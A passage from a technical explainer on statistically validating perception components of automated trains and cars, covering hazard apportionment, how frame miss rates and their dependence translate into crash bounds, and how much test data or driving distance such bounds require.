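The operator can also stop running the train in fog. With the same detector, the hazard rate over the remaining hours is then 10⁻⁸, eleven times lower than before. The improvement comes entirely from lower exposure to fog.

Excluding fog that occurs 1% of the time removes about 88 hours of service a year on a line that runs around the clock. Fog tends to affect many trains at once and often comes in the morning, when passengers need them. Some passengers would drive through the fog instead, and the railway's calculation would not include their risk. Excluding twenty independent conditions that each occur 1% of the time would leave the train available only 82% of the time.

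The lower rate also assumes that the train never runs in fog by mistake. If it failed to detect fog in a tenth of the foggy hours and kept running, the hazard rate would double to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Running more slowly in fog could preserve some of the service, but the engineers would have to show that the detector meets its limit at that speed.

In the AutomatedTrain project, engineers narrowed the task much further. Digitale Schiene Deutschland describes a train that carries no passengers, runs at no more than 40 km/h and uses no level crossings. It also runs under full supervision by the European train control system, so the obstacle detector does not have to prevent collisions with other trains. These restrictions reduce the number of dangerous situations and the harm a missed obstacle can cause, but they also rule out using the system for ordinary passenger service.

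## From the hazard rate to limits on perception errors

A tolerable hazard rate applies to a whole car or train, but engineers test a detector on images or point clouds, where they can only count wrong outputs. They therefore first divide the rate among the functions that can cause the hazard, which is called apportionment. Then they convert perception's share into an error limit that they can test.

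The road-vehicle standards leave most of this work to developers. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* how BMW assured the safety of its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. They criticise ISO 21448 for suggesting such a breakdown but being "vague on how to accomplish that", and ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already done it. Patel and Jung add that ISO 21448 uses the term "performance targets" for parts of a system without defining it.

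Developers could avoid the breakdown by testing only the complete vehicle. Werling and colleagues call this the "approval trap", because showing that a vehicle is reasonably safe would then take a large fleet and many years.

### Dividing the rate with a fault tree

A fault tree has the hazard at the top and the failures that can cause it below. Under an OR gate, any one failure can cause the hazard, so the failure rates add up. Under an AND gate, all the failures have to occur together, and their probabilities can be multiplied only if the failures are independent.

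*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) puts the accident rate of an average human driver in Germany at 10⁻⁵ per hour. Suppose the designers of the city car start from this rate, reserve a fifth of it (2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour) for running into a stopped car, and divide that fifth among the inputs of an OR gate. The shares are illustrative.

| Cause of running into a stopped car | Share per hour |
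|---|---|
| The detector misses the car | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The planner reacts wrongly to a car that perception reports | 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The brakes fail | 0.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Causes that nobody listed | 0.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The shares in the tree must add up to the total, but the tree does not determine the size of each. Designers can give a larger share to a function that is hard to improve if they reduce another function's share by the same amount. The model of Popov and colleagues can help them choose, because it calculates how the accident rate changes when perception misses hazards more often or for longer, or when the driving policy reacts wrongly to a hazard that perception has reported.

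The conversion from harm to behaviour in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* gives a rate for the vehicle, such as one unintended braking event in 800,000 km. The fault tree then derives limits for the components from this rate. The detector's limit is still per hour, but a test set is counted in frames rather than hours of operation.

### Obstacles met and obstacles hit

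Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, make this connection for a car that brakes automatically for objects in its path. Over a given distance,

expected collisions = expected obstacles × probability of hitting an obstacle

In their example, 0.01 obstacles per kilometre and a probability of 0.001 give 10⁻⁵ collisions per kilometre. At 40 km/h, this would be 4 × 10⁻⁴ collisions per hour.

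The two factors need different evidence. The number of obstacles depends on the roads in the operational design domain, so developers can count them from any vehicle that drives there. The probability of hitting one depends on the automated car, so developers have to measure it again whenever they change the detector.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues distinguish sufficient from necessary conditions for a component. If a component meets a sufficient condition, the vehicle meets its limit, provided the model is right. If it fails a necessary condition, the vehicle cannot meet its limit. Developers can save money by checking the necessary conditions early, because a detector that fails one needs no further testing.

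The assumed dependence between frames determines whether a measured miss rate can be used to argue that a car is safe or that it is unsafe. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 1% of frames, the obstacle is in view for ten frames, and the car hits it only if the detector misses it in all ten. If the misses are independent, the probability of a collision is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If the detector either sees an obstacle in every frame or never sees it, the probability is 1%. Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume this "all or nothing" worst case to argue that a car is safe. They assume independence only to argue that a car is unsafe, because a detector that exceeds its limit even under this favourable assumption is not good enough.

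### Hazardous misperception patterns

Salay and colleagues consider this model a simple, idealised illustration because it leaves out conditions that affect perception, such as rain. Their own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), includes these conditions and also covers errors more complicated than a missed obstacle.

The top claim in ISCaP limits the probability that a misperception causes a crash in a randomly chosen "state", a snapshot of the vehicle and its surroundings. Each frame has one state.

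Engineers divide this limit among hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving situation with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. In one pattern, a car is waiting to turn left at a junction, and for several frames its detector misses an oncoming vehicle or reports it too far away, so the car turns into the vehicle's path. Missing a vehicle driving away from the junction is not part of this pattern, because it would not cause this crash.

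The patterns must not overlap, or their limits could not simply be added. If a drive fits two patterns, engineers make the overlap a separate pattern. The sum also needs a remainder for unlisted situations. Salay and colleagues suggest basing it on a list of pre-crash scenarios from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. The list covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes and leaves 0.6%. This approach assumes that automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers.

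### Crash rate, misperception rate and exposure

For each pattern, the limit is a product of three factors:

crash probability per state = exposure × misperception rate × crash rate

Exposure is the probability that a state is the last in a drive through the situation, so each drive counts once. The misperception rate is the share of those drives that contain one of the dangerous error sequences. The crash rate is the share of drives with such a sequence that end in a crash.

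Suppose a car waits to turn left across traffic 20 times an hour, and an hour contains 36,000 states. The exposure is 20/36,000, or 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. If one turn in 100,000 contains a dangerous error sequence and half of those turns end in a crash, the product is a crash rate of 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ per state, or 10⁻⁴ per hour.

Engineers also have to show that misperception can't cause a crash in this situation without one of the listed sequences. Otherwise, the product would leave out some crashes. They can look for exceptions by simulating many drives and checking whether every drive that ends in a crash contains a listed sequence. The crash rate is easier to handle, because they can set it to 1 and accept an overestimate.

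Retraining the detector usually changes only the misperception rate. Exposure would change too if, for instance, the planner avoided busy roads because the detector performs poorly there.

### From conditions to single frames

The misperception rate is an average over the conditions that affect perception:

misperception rate = sum over all conditions of (rate in the condition × share of the condition)

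Salay and colleagues call these "perception-only" conditions, because they make errors more likely without changing how the vehicle has to drive. They suggest using a checklist such as CV-HAZOP to find these conditions. Drives without a special condition form the nominal case. The shares can come from general sources, such as weather records for rain or sales statistics for car colours, but engineers have to check that they apply to the specific situation. For example, rain is more common than average during drives on slippery roads.

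The rate in each condition is still a rate of error sequences, whereas tests count errors in single frames. A formula that Salay and colleagues call the "linking expression" gives the probability of a dangerous sequence from the frame error rate. The formula can differ between conditions because misses are not grouped the same way in all of them.

The frame error rate counts only the errors that belong to the pattern. For a stopped car ahead, a frame counts as an error if the detector misses that car, whatever it reports about parked cars or pedestrians. The published definition of the rate misprints the symbol for "is in" as "is not in". Read literally, it gives the share of frames without the dangerous error, which would be 94.8% in the case study. The case study counts misses, as intended, and gets 5.2%.

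### The stopped car, calculated in full

The case study applies these steps to the car approaching a stopped car at 40 km/h. Comfortable braking takes 5.5 s, so the approach has at most 55 frames at ten frames a second. The dangerous pattern is 14 or more misses in these frames, consecutive or not. Salay and colleagues set the crash rate to 1.

To estimate exposure, they assume there is a junction every 500 m and a stopped car at each one. The ego vehicle travels 1.11 m per state, so the exposure is 1.11/500, or about 0.0022. Their only special condition is a crowded scene, defined as more than ten objects within 40 m.

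The linking expression assumes that misses are independent from frame to frame. With *p* as the frame miss rate, the probability of a dangerous sequence is

*P*(14 or more misses) = sum from *k* = 14 to 55 of C(55, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(55, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* frames out of 55. For *p*, they use the 99% upper bounds from their test. (An intermediate formula in the paper starts the sum at 1. That would give the probability of at least one miss, which is about 98% for uncrowded scenes, but the published results match a sum that starts at 14.)

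| | Uncrowded | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the frame miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Probability of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution per approach | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. Multiplying this by the exposure of 0.0022 gives the final bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per state. Salay and colleagues do not determine the remainder for all other situations.

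Crowded scenes make up about 4% of the total but contribute 89% of the bound because the test included only 67 crowded frames, not because the detector performed worse in them. If the same 4.5% miss rate had come from 1,479 crowded frames, their frame bound would have been about 0.059 and the total bound about nine times lower. On paper, the easiest way to lower the bound would therefore be to record more crowded scenes rather than retrain the detector.

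The sum of binomial terms amplifies differences in the frame bound. The bound is only 1.6 times as high for crowded scenes as for uncrowded ones, but the probability of 14 or more misses is 180 times as high.

### Per frame, per approach, per hour

A bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ applies to a single state, which lasts a tenth of a second. There are 36,000 states in an hour, so the bound is about 0.008 per hour, or one collision in 125 hours. This is much higher than the 10⁻⁷ per hour that Gleirscher and colleagues use for freight trains. Counting approaches gives the same result. At 40 km/h, with a stopped car every 500 m, the car makes 80 approaches an hour, and 80 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ is also about 0.008.

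| Unit | Bound | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Sum over both conditions |
| State | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | Approach × 0.0022 |
| Hour | 0.008 | State × 36,000 |
| Kilometre | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Hour / 40 |

The hourly figure is 800 times the human accident rate of 10⁻⁵ and 8,000 times the share of 10⁻⁶ assigned to missed cars in the fault tree. Salay and colleagues do not compare their bound with any limit. They present the case study, which uses a detector trained for research, as a demonstration of the method.

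A limit therefore needs a unit, and each conversion between units adds an assumption. Converting a rate per approach to a rate per hour requires the number of stopped cars the vehicle meets per hour, which the case study assumes instead of measuring. On a motorway with few stopped cars, the same detector would have a much lower hourly rate but would be no more likely to detect each one. The figure per state also depends on the frame rate. Doubling the frame rate to 20 snapshots a second would halve the figure if the risk per approach stayed the same.

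### A large margin if misses are independent

The bound is very cautious in one respect, because it treats 14 scattered misses as a crash. If the tracker already has the stopped car in its record, a collision needs at least one run of nine misses. With independent misses, the probability of such a run at a frame miss rate *p* is at most

*p*⁹ × (1 + 46 × (1 − *p*))

because a run can start at the first frame or at any of the next 46, where a detection has to come just before it. This gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ for uncrowded scenes and 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ for crowded ones. Weighted by their shares, the total is 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ per approach, or about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

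This is about 18,000 times lower than the published bound and would meet the limit of 10⁻⁶. The detector and test results are unchanged, and the calculation depends entirely on the assumption that a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely.

### When misses come together

That assumption is doubtful for a stopped car, which looks almost the same from one frame to the next.

*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) states that detections at nearby times are "highly correlated" and gives an example from KITTI, which Salay and colleagues also used. A detector tracks a car, loses it for three frames and then finds it again, likely because the car is far away and has black surfaces that absorb the laser light. If a tracker assumed that misses were independent and each had a probability of 5%, these three misses would lower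 its estimate of the probability that the car still exists from 99.9% to 11%. The estimate would fall this far because three such misses in a row, with a probability of 1 in 8,000, would be less likely than the car having gone.

Motro and Ghosh instead give each car a hidden property, "detectable" or not, which tends to persist from frame to frame. In the long run, a car is still detectable 95% of the time, but after the same three misses its probability of existing is 0.875. With this change and a similar one for false detections, tracking on KITTI improved notably for all three detectors they tested, as one would expect if errors persist.

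Simulations also show that the grouping of misses affects safety. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) varied the perception errors of a simulated car following another vehicle. The car had fewer collisions when it detected the vehicle more often, but the length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

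Salay and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They consider independence appropriate for "typical" cars, but they expect that a perception component that misses an unusual car in one frame will probably miss it in all later frames too. They propose separate linking expressions for typical and unusual cars as future work.

### The bound without independence

Suppose that the detector either misses the stopped car in every frame of an approach or never misses it. A frame miss rate of 6.7% then means that it misses the car throughout in 6.7% of approaches, and the binomial sum no longer applies. The new total is

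0.973 × 0.067 + 0.043 × 0.110 = 0.070 per approach

or 700 times the published bound. Multiplied by the exposure, this is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per state, or more than five collisions an hour. No one would put such a car on the road, and the real detector is presumably far better than this. But the 1,546 test frames do not rule it out, because they give only the share of misses and not how the misses are grouped.

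The dependence does not have to be complete to cause most of this increase. The table gives the results for misses in groups of different lengths, with each group independent of the others and the same frame bounds as before. (For groups of two, the approach has 56 frames instead of 55.)

| Length of each group | Uncrowded | Crowded | Both, per approach | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame (independent) | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0021 | 0.0001 | 0.008 |
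| Two frames | 0.0020 | 0.029 | 0.0032 | 0.26 |
| Five frames (half a second) | 0.033 | 0.112 | 0.037 | 3.0 |
| Whole approach | 0.067 | 0.110 | 0.070 | 5.6 |

The total rises 32-fold if misses come in groups of two frames, and 370-fold if the groups last half a second. Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the bound if misses are independent, but only 7% if they last for the whole approach. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore collect more crowded scenes, even though most of the risk might come from unusual cars on quiet streets.

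The "all or nothing" assumption of Vaicenavicius and colleagues is the worst case only when a hazard requires missing the car in every frame. Here, 14 consecutive misses are enough. If all misses came in runs of exactly 14 frames, a frame miss rate of 6.7% would allow a dangerous run in up to 55 × 0.067/14, or 26%, of approaches.

### A few cars that the detector never sees

The real situation is probably a mixture, with most cars typical and a few that the detector misses throughout. If *u* is the share of these unusual cars, then

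*P*(dangerous sequence) = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *P*(14 or more misses for a typical car)

If the detector misses one stopped car in 10,000 in every frame, perhaps a matt black trailer or a car with a mattress on its roof, *u* is 10⁻⁴, which alone equals the published bound. If it misses one car in 100 this way, *u* is 0.01, or 100 times the bound, even though these cars would add at most one percentage point to the frame miss rate.

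Improving the detector on typical cars would barely reduce this risk. A larger test set would help only if it contained more individual cars, because 50 frames of one car provide little information about unusual cars.

### Working back from the limit to the detector

The same formulas can be used in the other direction to set a requirement. The fault tree allowed 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour for missed cars, which at 80 approaches an hour is 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ per approach. The corresponding frame limit depends on the assumption about dependence:

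| Assumption | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Misses are independent, and any 14 cause a crash | Miss the car in at most 3.8% of frames |
| The detector misses a car in every frame or in none | Miss the car in at most 0.00000125% of frames |
| Typical and unusual cars differ | Never see at most one car in 80 million, even with no dangerous sequences for typical cars |

The detector in the case study missed 5.2% of uncrowded frames, so under the independence assumption it seems to need only a modest improvement. Under the "all or nothing" assumption, the limit is three million times stricter, and no feasible test could confirm that a single detector meets it. The choice of assumption therefore affects the requirement far more than any plausible change to the hazard rate or its apportionment.

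Designers can reduce the gap by measuring how long misses last instead of assuming it. The model of Popov and colleagues includes how long perception overlooks a hazard. For driving below 15 m/s between junctions, overlooked hazards end at a rate of 2,250 per hour, either because perception detects them late or because an accident happens. They therefore last 1.6 s on average. At this constant rate, 42% of overlooked hazards would last at least 1.4 s, the length of 14 frames. If frames were instead independent and 6.7% of them were misses, a miss would almost never last that long. The rate comes from a different perception system and dataset, so it cannot simply replace the binomial formula in the stopped-car calculation, but developers could measure the same rate for their own detector.

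Developers can also count approaches instead of frames. In an example, Werling and colleagues use 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians and count a sensor as having failed if it does not detect the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. This count includes any dependence between the frames of an encounter, so it needs no linking expression and can be compared directly with the limit of 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ per approach. However, each approach then provides one result instead of 55, and developers still have to make sure that the encounters differ enough in cars, places and weather to count as independent.

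## How much test data a bound needs

A detector that passes every test may still fail in service, because a short test can easily miss a rare failure. A test with no failures gives an upper bound on the failure probability, and the bound falls as the number of independent trials grows.

### A test without failures

If a detector fails with probability *p* in each trial, it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is only 5%:

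(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up from 2.996. After 100 trials without a failure, the rule gives 3% and the exact formula 2.95%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The exact formula also gives the 299 independent units that Patel and Jung need to choose a threshold for a 1% limit, because 299 is the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05.

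The rule also applies to hours of operation. To show that a hazard occurs at most once in ten million hours, the limit proposed for freight trains, a test needs about 30 million hours without an event. One vehicle running day and night would take 3,400 years. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would take six years, but the trains would have to enter service before anyone had shown that they were safe. The car that may miss a stopped car in at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ of its approaches needs a test of 240 million approaches without a miss.

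A system also has to be much better than its limit to have a good chance of passing. A train with a true hazard rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ per hour has a 5% chance of getting through 30 million hours without an event. At half that rate the chance is 22%, and at a tenth of the original rate it is 74%.

### Tests with failures

If the detector fails *k* times in *n* trials, the exact upper bound is the value of *p* that solves

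sum from *i* = 0 to *k* of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. At this value of *p*, a test would produce *k* or fewer failures only 5% of the time. For rare failures, the bound is close to a fixed number divided by *n*:

| Failures | Bound at 95% | Bound at 99% | Hours needed for 10⁻⁷ per hour, at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 4.6/*n* | 30 million |
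| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 6.6/*n* | 47 million |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 8.4/*n* | 63 million |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 10.0/*n* | 78 million |
| 10 | 17.0/*n* | 20.1/*n* | 170 million |

Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) uses it for detection probabilities because its true confidence is never lower than the stated confidence. Approximate bounds don't guarantee this, and *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* warns that keeping them conservative takes extra care.

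### Three misses in 67 crowded frames

The stopped-car case study shows how much the choice of bound can matter. Salay and colleagues found 3 misses in 67 crowded frames, a miss rate of 4.5%, and calculated the bound from a normal distribution:

0.045 + 2.58 × √(0.045 × 0.955/67) = 0.045 + 0.065 = 0.110

The factor 2.58 belongs to a two-sided 99% interval, which leaves 0.5% on each side. As an upper bound, 0.110 should therefore hold with 99.5% confidence. The exact bound at that level solves

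(1 − *p*)⁶⁷ + 67*p*(1 − *p*)⁶⁶ + 2,211*p*²(1 − *p*)⁶⁵ + 47,905*p*³(1 − *p*)⁶⁴ = 0.005

which gives *p* = 0.154. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.110 would produce three or fewer misses in 5.4% of such tests, so the published bound really has a confidence of about 95%.

Salay and colleagues justify using the normal distribution by noting that their sample has more than 30 frames. But the approximation's accuracy also depends on the number of misses, and three are too few. With no misses in 67 frames, their formula would give a bound of zero, while the exact bound is 7.6%.

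The difference grows in the next step, which calculates the probability of 14 or more misses in the 55 frames of an approach.

| | Normal approximation | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| Frame miss rate, crowded scenes | 0.110 | 0.154 |
| Probability of 14 or more misses | 0.0021 | 0.036 |
| Contribution of crowded scenes per approach | 0.00009 | 0.0016 |
| Total per hour, all scenes | 0.008 | 0.13 |

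When the frame bound is 1.4 times as high, the bound on the probability of a dangerous sequence is 18 times as high. The bound for the whole case study rises from one collision in 125 hours to one in eight hours. The bound for uncrowded scenes hardly changes (0.067 against about 0.069), because 77 misses in 1,479 frames are enough for the approximation to work. Both columns are still calculated as if every frame were independent.

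### Confidence in several bounds at once

A safety argument usually relies on many bounds, and each may be wrong. If developers give a separate 95% bound for each of ten conditions, the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 50%. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* solves this by dividing the permitted error probability by the number of conditions, and Patel and Jung call for the same division when an argument uses several of their verdicts.

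With ten conditions, 95% confidence overall requires 99.5% confidence in each bound. The zero-failure rule then becomes 5.3/*n* instead of 3/*n*, so each condition needs about 77% more data for the same bound.

### From an acceptance criterion to a driving distance

ISO 21448 turns an acceptance criterion into a test distance with a Poisson model. The model assumes that hazardous events occur independently and at a constant average rate per kilometre. If the true rate equals the limit *A*, a drive of length *τ* then contains no event with probability e^(−*Aτ*). Setting this probability to α gives the required distance:

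*τ* = −ln(α)/*A*

In the braking example, demonstrating the limit of one collision in 40 million km at 95% confidence requires 120 million km without a collision. Demonstrating the equivalent limit of one unintended braking event in 800,000 km requires 2.4 million km without such an event. The test drives also have to cover the conditions of service, since 2.4 million km driven in summer provide little evidence about performance in snow.

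The standard does not prescribe a confidence level. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, the standard's example uses 67%, and moving to 99% would take 4.6 times the distance. But the formula gives a factor of 4.2 when starting from 67%, and a factor of 4.6 fits a starting level of 63%. At 63%, the required distance is 1/*A*, and a vehicle exactly at the limit would pass more than one test in three.

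If an event occurs before the end, the vehicle has failed the test, and developers may not keep driving until the result is a pass. Suppose they plan a test that allows no events at 95% confidence but, after one event, extend it to the distance that the table requires for one event. A vehicle exactly at the limit then passes with a probability of 7.6% instead of 5%, because it has had two chances to pass.

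### Ten ways to shorten the distance

Betschinske and colleagues searched the literature for ways to reduce this distance without lowering safety. Some approaches change the limit or the statistics, others get more information from each kilometre, and the rest replace field data with simulation or planned tests. The table summarises their assessment.

| Approach | How it saves distance | Main weakness |
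|---|---|---|
| Convert the limit on harm to one on behaviour | Events are more frequent | The conversion may overlook dependences |
| Split the behaviour into trigger and response | Each part is more frequent | Results from an older system may not apply |
| Use redundant channels | Each channel gets a looser limit | Channels may share failures |
| Lower the confidence | Less evidence is enough | Hard to justify |
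| Test sequentially | Developers may check the result during the test | Seldom shortens a test without events |
| Use Bayesian statistics | Earlier knowledge counts | No agreed way to express that knowledge |
| Choose demanding routes | Failures show up sooner | The correction for the route is unsolved |
| Extrapolate from near misses | Near misses are frequent | The result depends on how near misses are measured |
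| Replay old recordings | No new drives | Unproven for new sensors |
| Test chosen scenarios | Each test is short | No agreed threshold for coverage |

They subjectively rated each approach on four criteria: whether developers can calculate the saving, what could invalidate the result, what is still missing before use, and whether the approach works without knowledge of the system's internals. They rated converting the limit highest, but found no approach that is both widely accepted and fully worked out, and none that can fully replace field tests. Even scenario-based testing, which they expect to shape future practice, needs field data to show that the scenarios cover real traffic.

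Their earlier work splits unintended braking into a false collision prediction and the decision to brake. Suppose at most one false prediction in ten triggers the brakes. The limit of one unintended braking event in 800,000 km then becomes one false prediction in 80,000 km. Confirming this takes 240,000 km without a false prediction, instead of 2.4 million km without unintended braking. But the one-in-ten rate also needs an upper bound, which takes data to establish. If each bound has 95% confidence, the combined result has at least 90%.

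With a 1% chance of passing a bad system, sequential testing needs less distance than the standard minimum only if developers accept a chance of more than about 92% of rejecting a good one.

### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

Developers can test in rain and fog more often than these conditions occur in service, then correct for the difference using an operational profile, which gives the frequency of each condition in service. They weight the failure probability in each condition by that frequency, as in the stopped-car calculation.

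Dong, Huang and colleagues apply this to single inputs in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. Their model divides the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell, it estimates how often inputs from that cell will occur, and uses small variations of known inputs to estimate what share of them the classifier gets wrong. The sum of these error shares, weighted by how often each cell occurs, is the probability of misclassifying a random input. The method gets more information from each labelled image, but only if all inputs in a cell have the same correct label and the estimated frequencies match those in service.

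*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses larger units, such as "rain, strong wind, daytime", and assumes that the failure probability is roughly constant within each one. If the system is only 70% sure that it is raining, a result counts as 0.7 of a trial in rain and 0.3 of a trial in dry weather. The overall estimate also includes an explicit share of uncertainty, which shows developers where they lack data.

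An expected failure probability is not an upper bound. After 18 successes and no failures in one situation, for example, it is 5% with neutral starting values, while the 95% upper bound from the zero-failure formula is 15%.

Weighting by itself does not reduce the total amount of driving either. For the train with half of its limit allocated to fog, confirming the fog limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour takes 600,000 event-free hours in fog. Confirming the other half takes about 60 million event-free hours without fog, twice the original total. Weighting helps when the train later moves to a foggier line, because the engineers only have to change the weights.

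### Prior evidence in conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference combines test results with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believed about the failure rate before the test. A well-founded prior can shorten the test, for example when a simple, separately verified safety function backs up the detector. But few people can justify a probability for every possible failure rate, and the result depends heavily on those probabilities when the test produces no failures.

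Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore ask for much less. The assessor only states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Many priors fit this statement, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the least favourable result. For a test without failures, this prior places θ at the goal itself and the rest just above the claimed bound *p*. The confidence that the rate is below *p* is then at least

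θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

In one example, a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars cause no more fatalities per mile than human drivers in the United States, whose rate is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. Its engineering goal is a rate a hundred times lower.

| Confidence in the goal before the test | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| No prior, classical test | 275 million |
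| 90% | 69 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

By the formula, the two methods need about the same distance when the prior confidence is 50%. At a prior confidence of 95%, the required distance is zero, because the assessor already has the confidence the test was supposed to provide. For the freight train, 90% prior confidence in a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would reduce the 30 million hours to 7.5 million, which would take a single train 860 years.

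The case for safety then depends largely on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that later proved free of safety faults. Few such records exist for a new kind of learned detector. Betschinske and colleagues recommend a neutral prior until there is an accepted way to set the prior.

Conservative inference cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however much testing is done. Failures also increase the required testing more than they do in a classical test. In an example with 43 fatalities, the method needs 79 billion miles and the classical test 5 billion. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests whose results may depend on one another and finds that consecutive failures require more testing than the same number of scattered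 ones.

### Simulation and importance sampling

Simulation makes rare situations easy to repeat without more driving, but it relies on the assumption that simulated sensors, surroundings and vehicles produce the same failures as real ones. Betschinske and colleagues consider current models too inaccurate to replace field tests completely, and even small errors in a model can change the outcome considerably.

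Importance sampling further reduces the number of runs needed. Developers test more of the situations in which they expect failures, then weight each failure by its situation's share in service divided by its share in the test.

Suppose low sun makes up 1% of the distance driven in service but 50% of a simulated test of one million km. Each failure in low sun then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each other failure has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the test produces 20 failures in low sun and one elsewhere, the estimated rate in service is 20 × 0.02 + 1.98 = 2.38 failures per million km. The failure outside low sun contributes 83% of this estimate.

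The method therefore works well only if developers know where most failures occur. If they concentrate testing on low sun but the detector fails mostly on overcast days, the estimate is less certain than one from ordinary driving. For real test routes, calculating the weights also requires a statistical description of everything on the route that affects the system. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had used importance sampling this way in field tests.

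### A proposed certificate for image disturbances

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate based on artificially disturbed images. A public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances, such as glare, scratches on the lens or sensor noise. The developer then draws images that the network classifies correctly, adds random disturbances within that range and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong class. The method fits a normal distribution to these values and uses it to calculate how often a disturbance would cause an error. It then averages the results over all images and adds a margin for the sample size.

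The guarantee covers random disturbances of the specified size around images that the network already classifies correctly. It does not cover a car that the network misses in the undisturbed image, or weather and objects outside the specified range. The guarantee also fails if the values do not follow a normal distribution, because the method fits one to estimate the probability of errors too rare to appear in the sample.

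Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with an emergency braking system and a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but they report no measurements from one. The sample size would be a serious obstacle. The inequality they use for the margin requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ images to reach a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, while the zero-failure rule would require 4.6 billion. They also compare an hourly limit with a probability per image. At ten images a second, 10⁻⁹ per image could mean up to 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ errors per hour.

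### The limits of testing alone

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing alone cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates required of some critical software. Under the zero-failure rule, demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the aviation limit for catastrophic failures, takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one system.

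A good record gives only limited assurance. Someone who starts without favouring any failure rate and then sees a million failure-free hours should assign a probability of only 50% to another million without failure.

Zhao, Strigini and colleagues use prior evidence to reduce the testing needed, though they accept that some targets will remain too strict to verify in practice. A less strict target is practical to verify. For an industrial vehicle allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, their method needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles with a strong prior, while a classical test needs two to three times as many.

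Another option is to predict less far ahead. After the same million failure-free hours, the probability that the next 100,000 will also be failure-free is 91%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues that builds on this idea. An operator starts with a small deployment, calculates a cautious prediction for a limited period, and expands as evidence accumulates. This keeps the early risk small, but the operator collects part of the evidence while people are already exposed to the system.

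These replies add assumptions about the design, the simulator or the future, and those assumptions need their own evidence. The original argument was about testing alone, so the replies don't refute it.

### What retraining does to earlier evidence

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that a reliability claim about a software version needs tests of that version. Retraining can change a detector's output on any image, including images it used to get right, so 30 million event-free hours with the old version do not automatically count as evidence for the new one.

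Recorded data often remain usable. In the safety case of Salay and colleagues, developers can recalculate the bounds on frame errors from the same test sets. Betschinske and colleagues describe replaying recorded drives through new software as common practice, and consider it sound if the developers have validated the replay and the sensors are unchanged. But a replay cannot show how other drivers would have reacted if the vehicle had braked differently.

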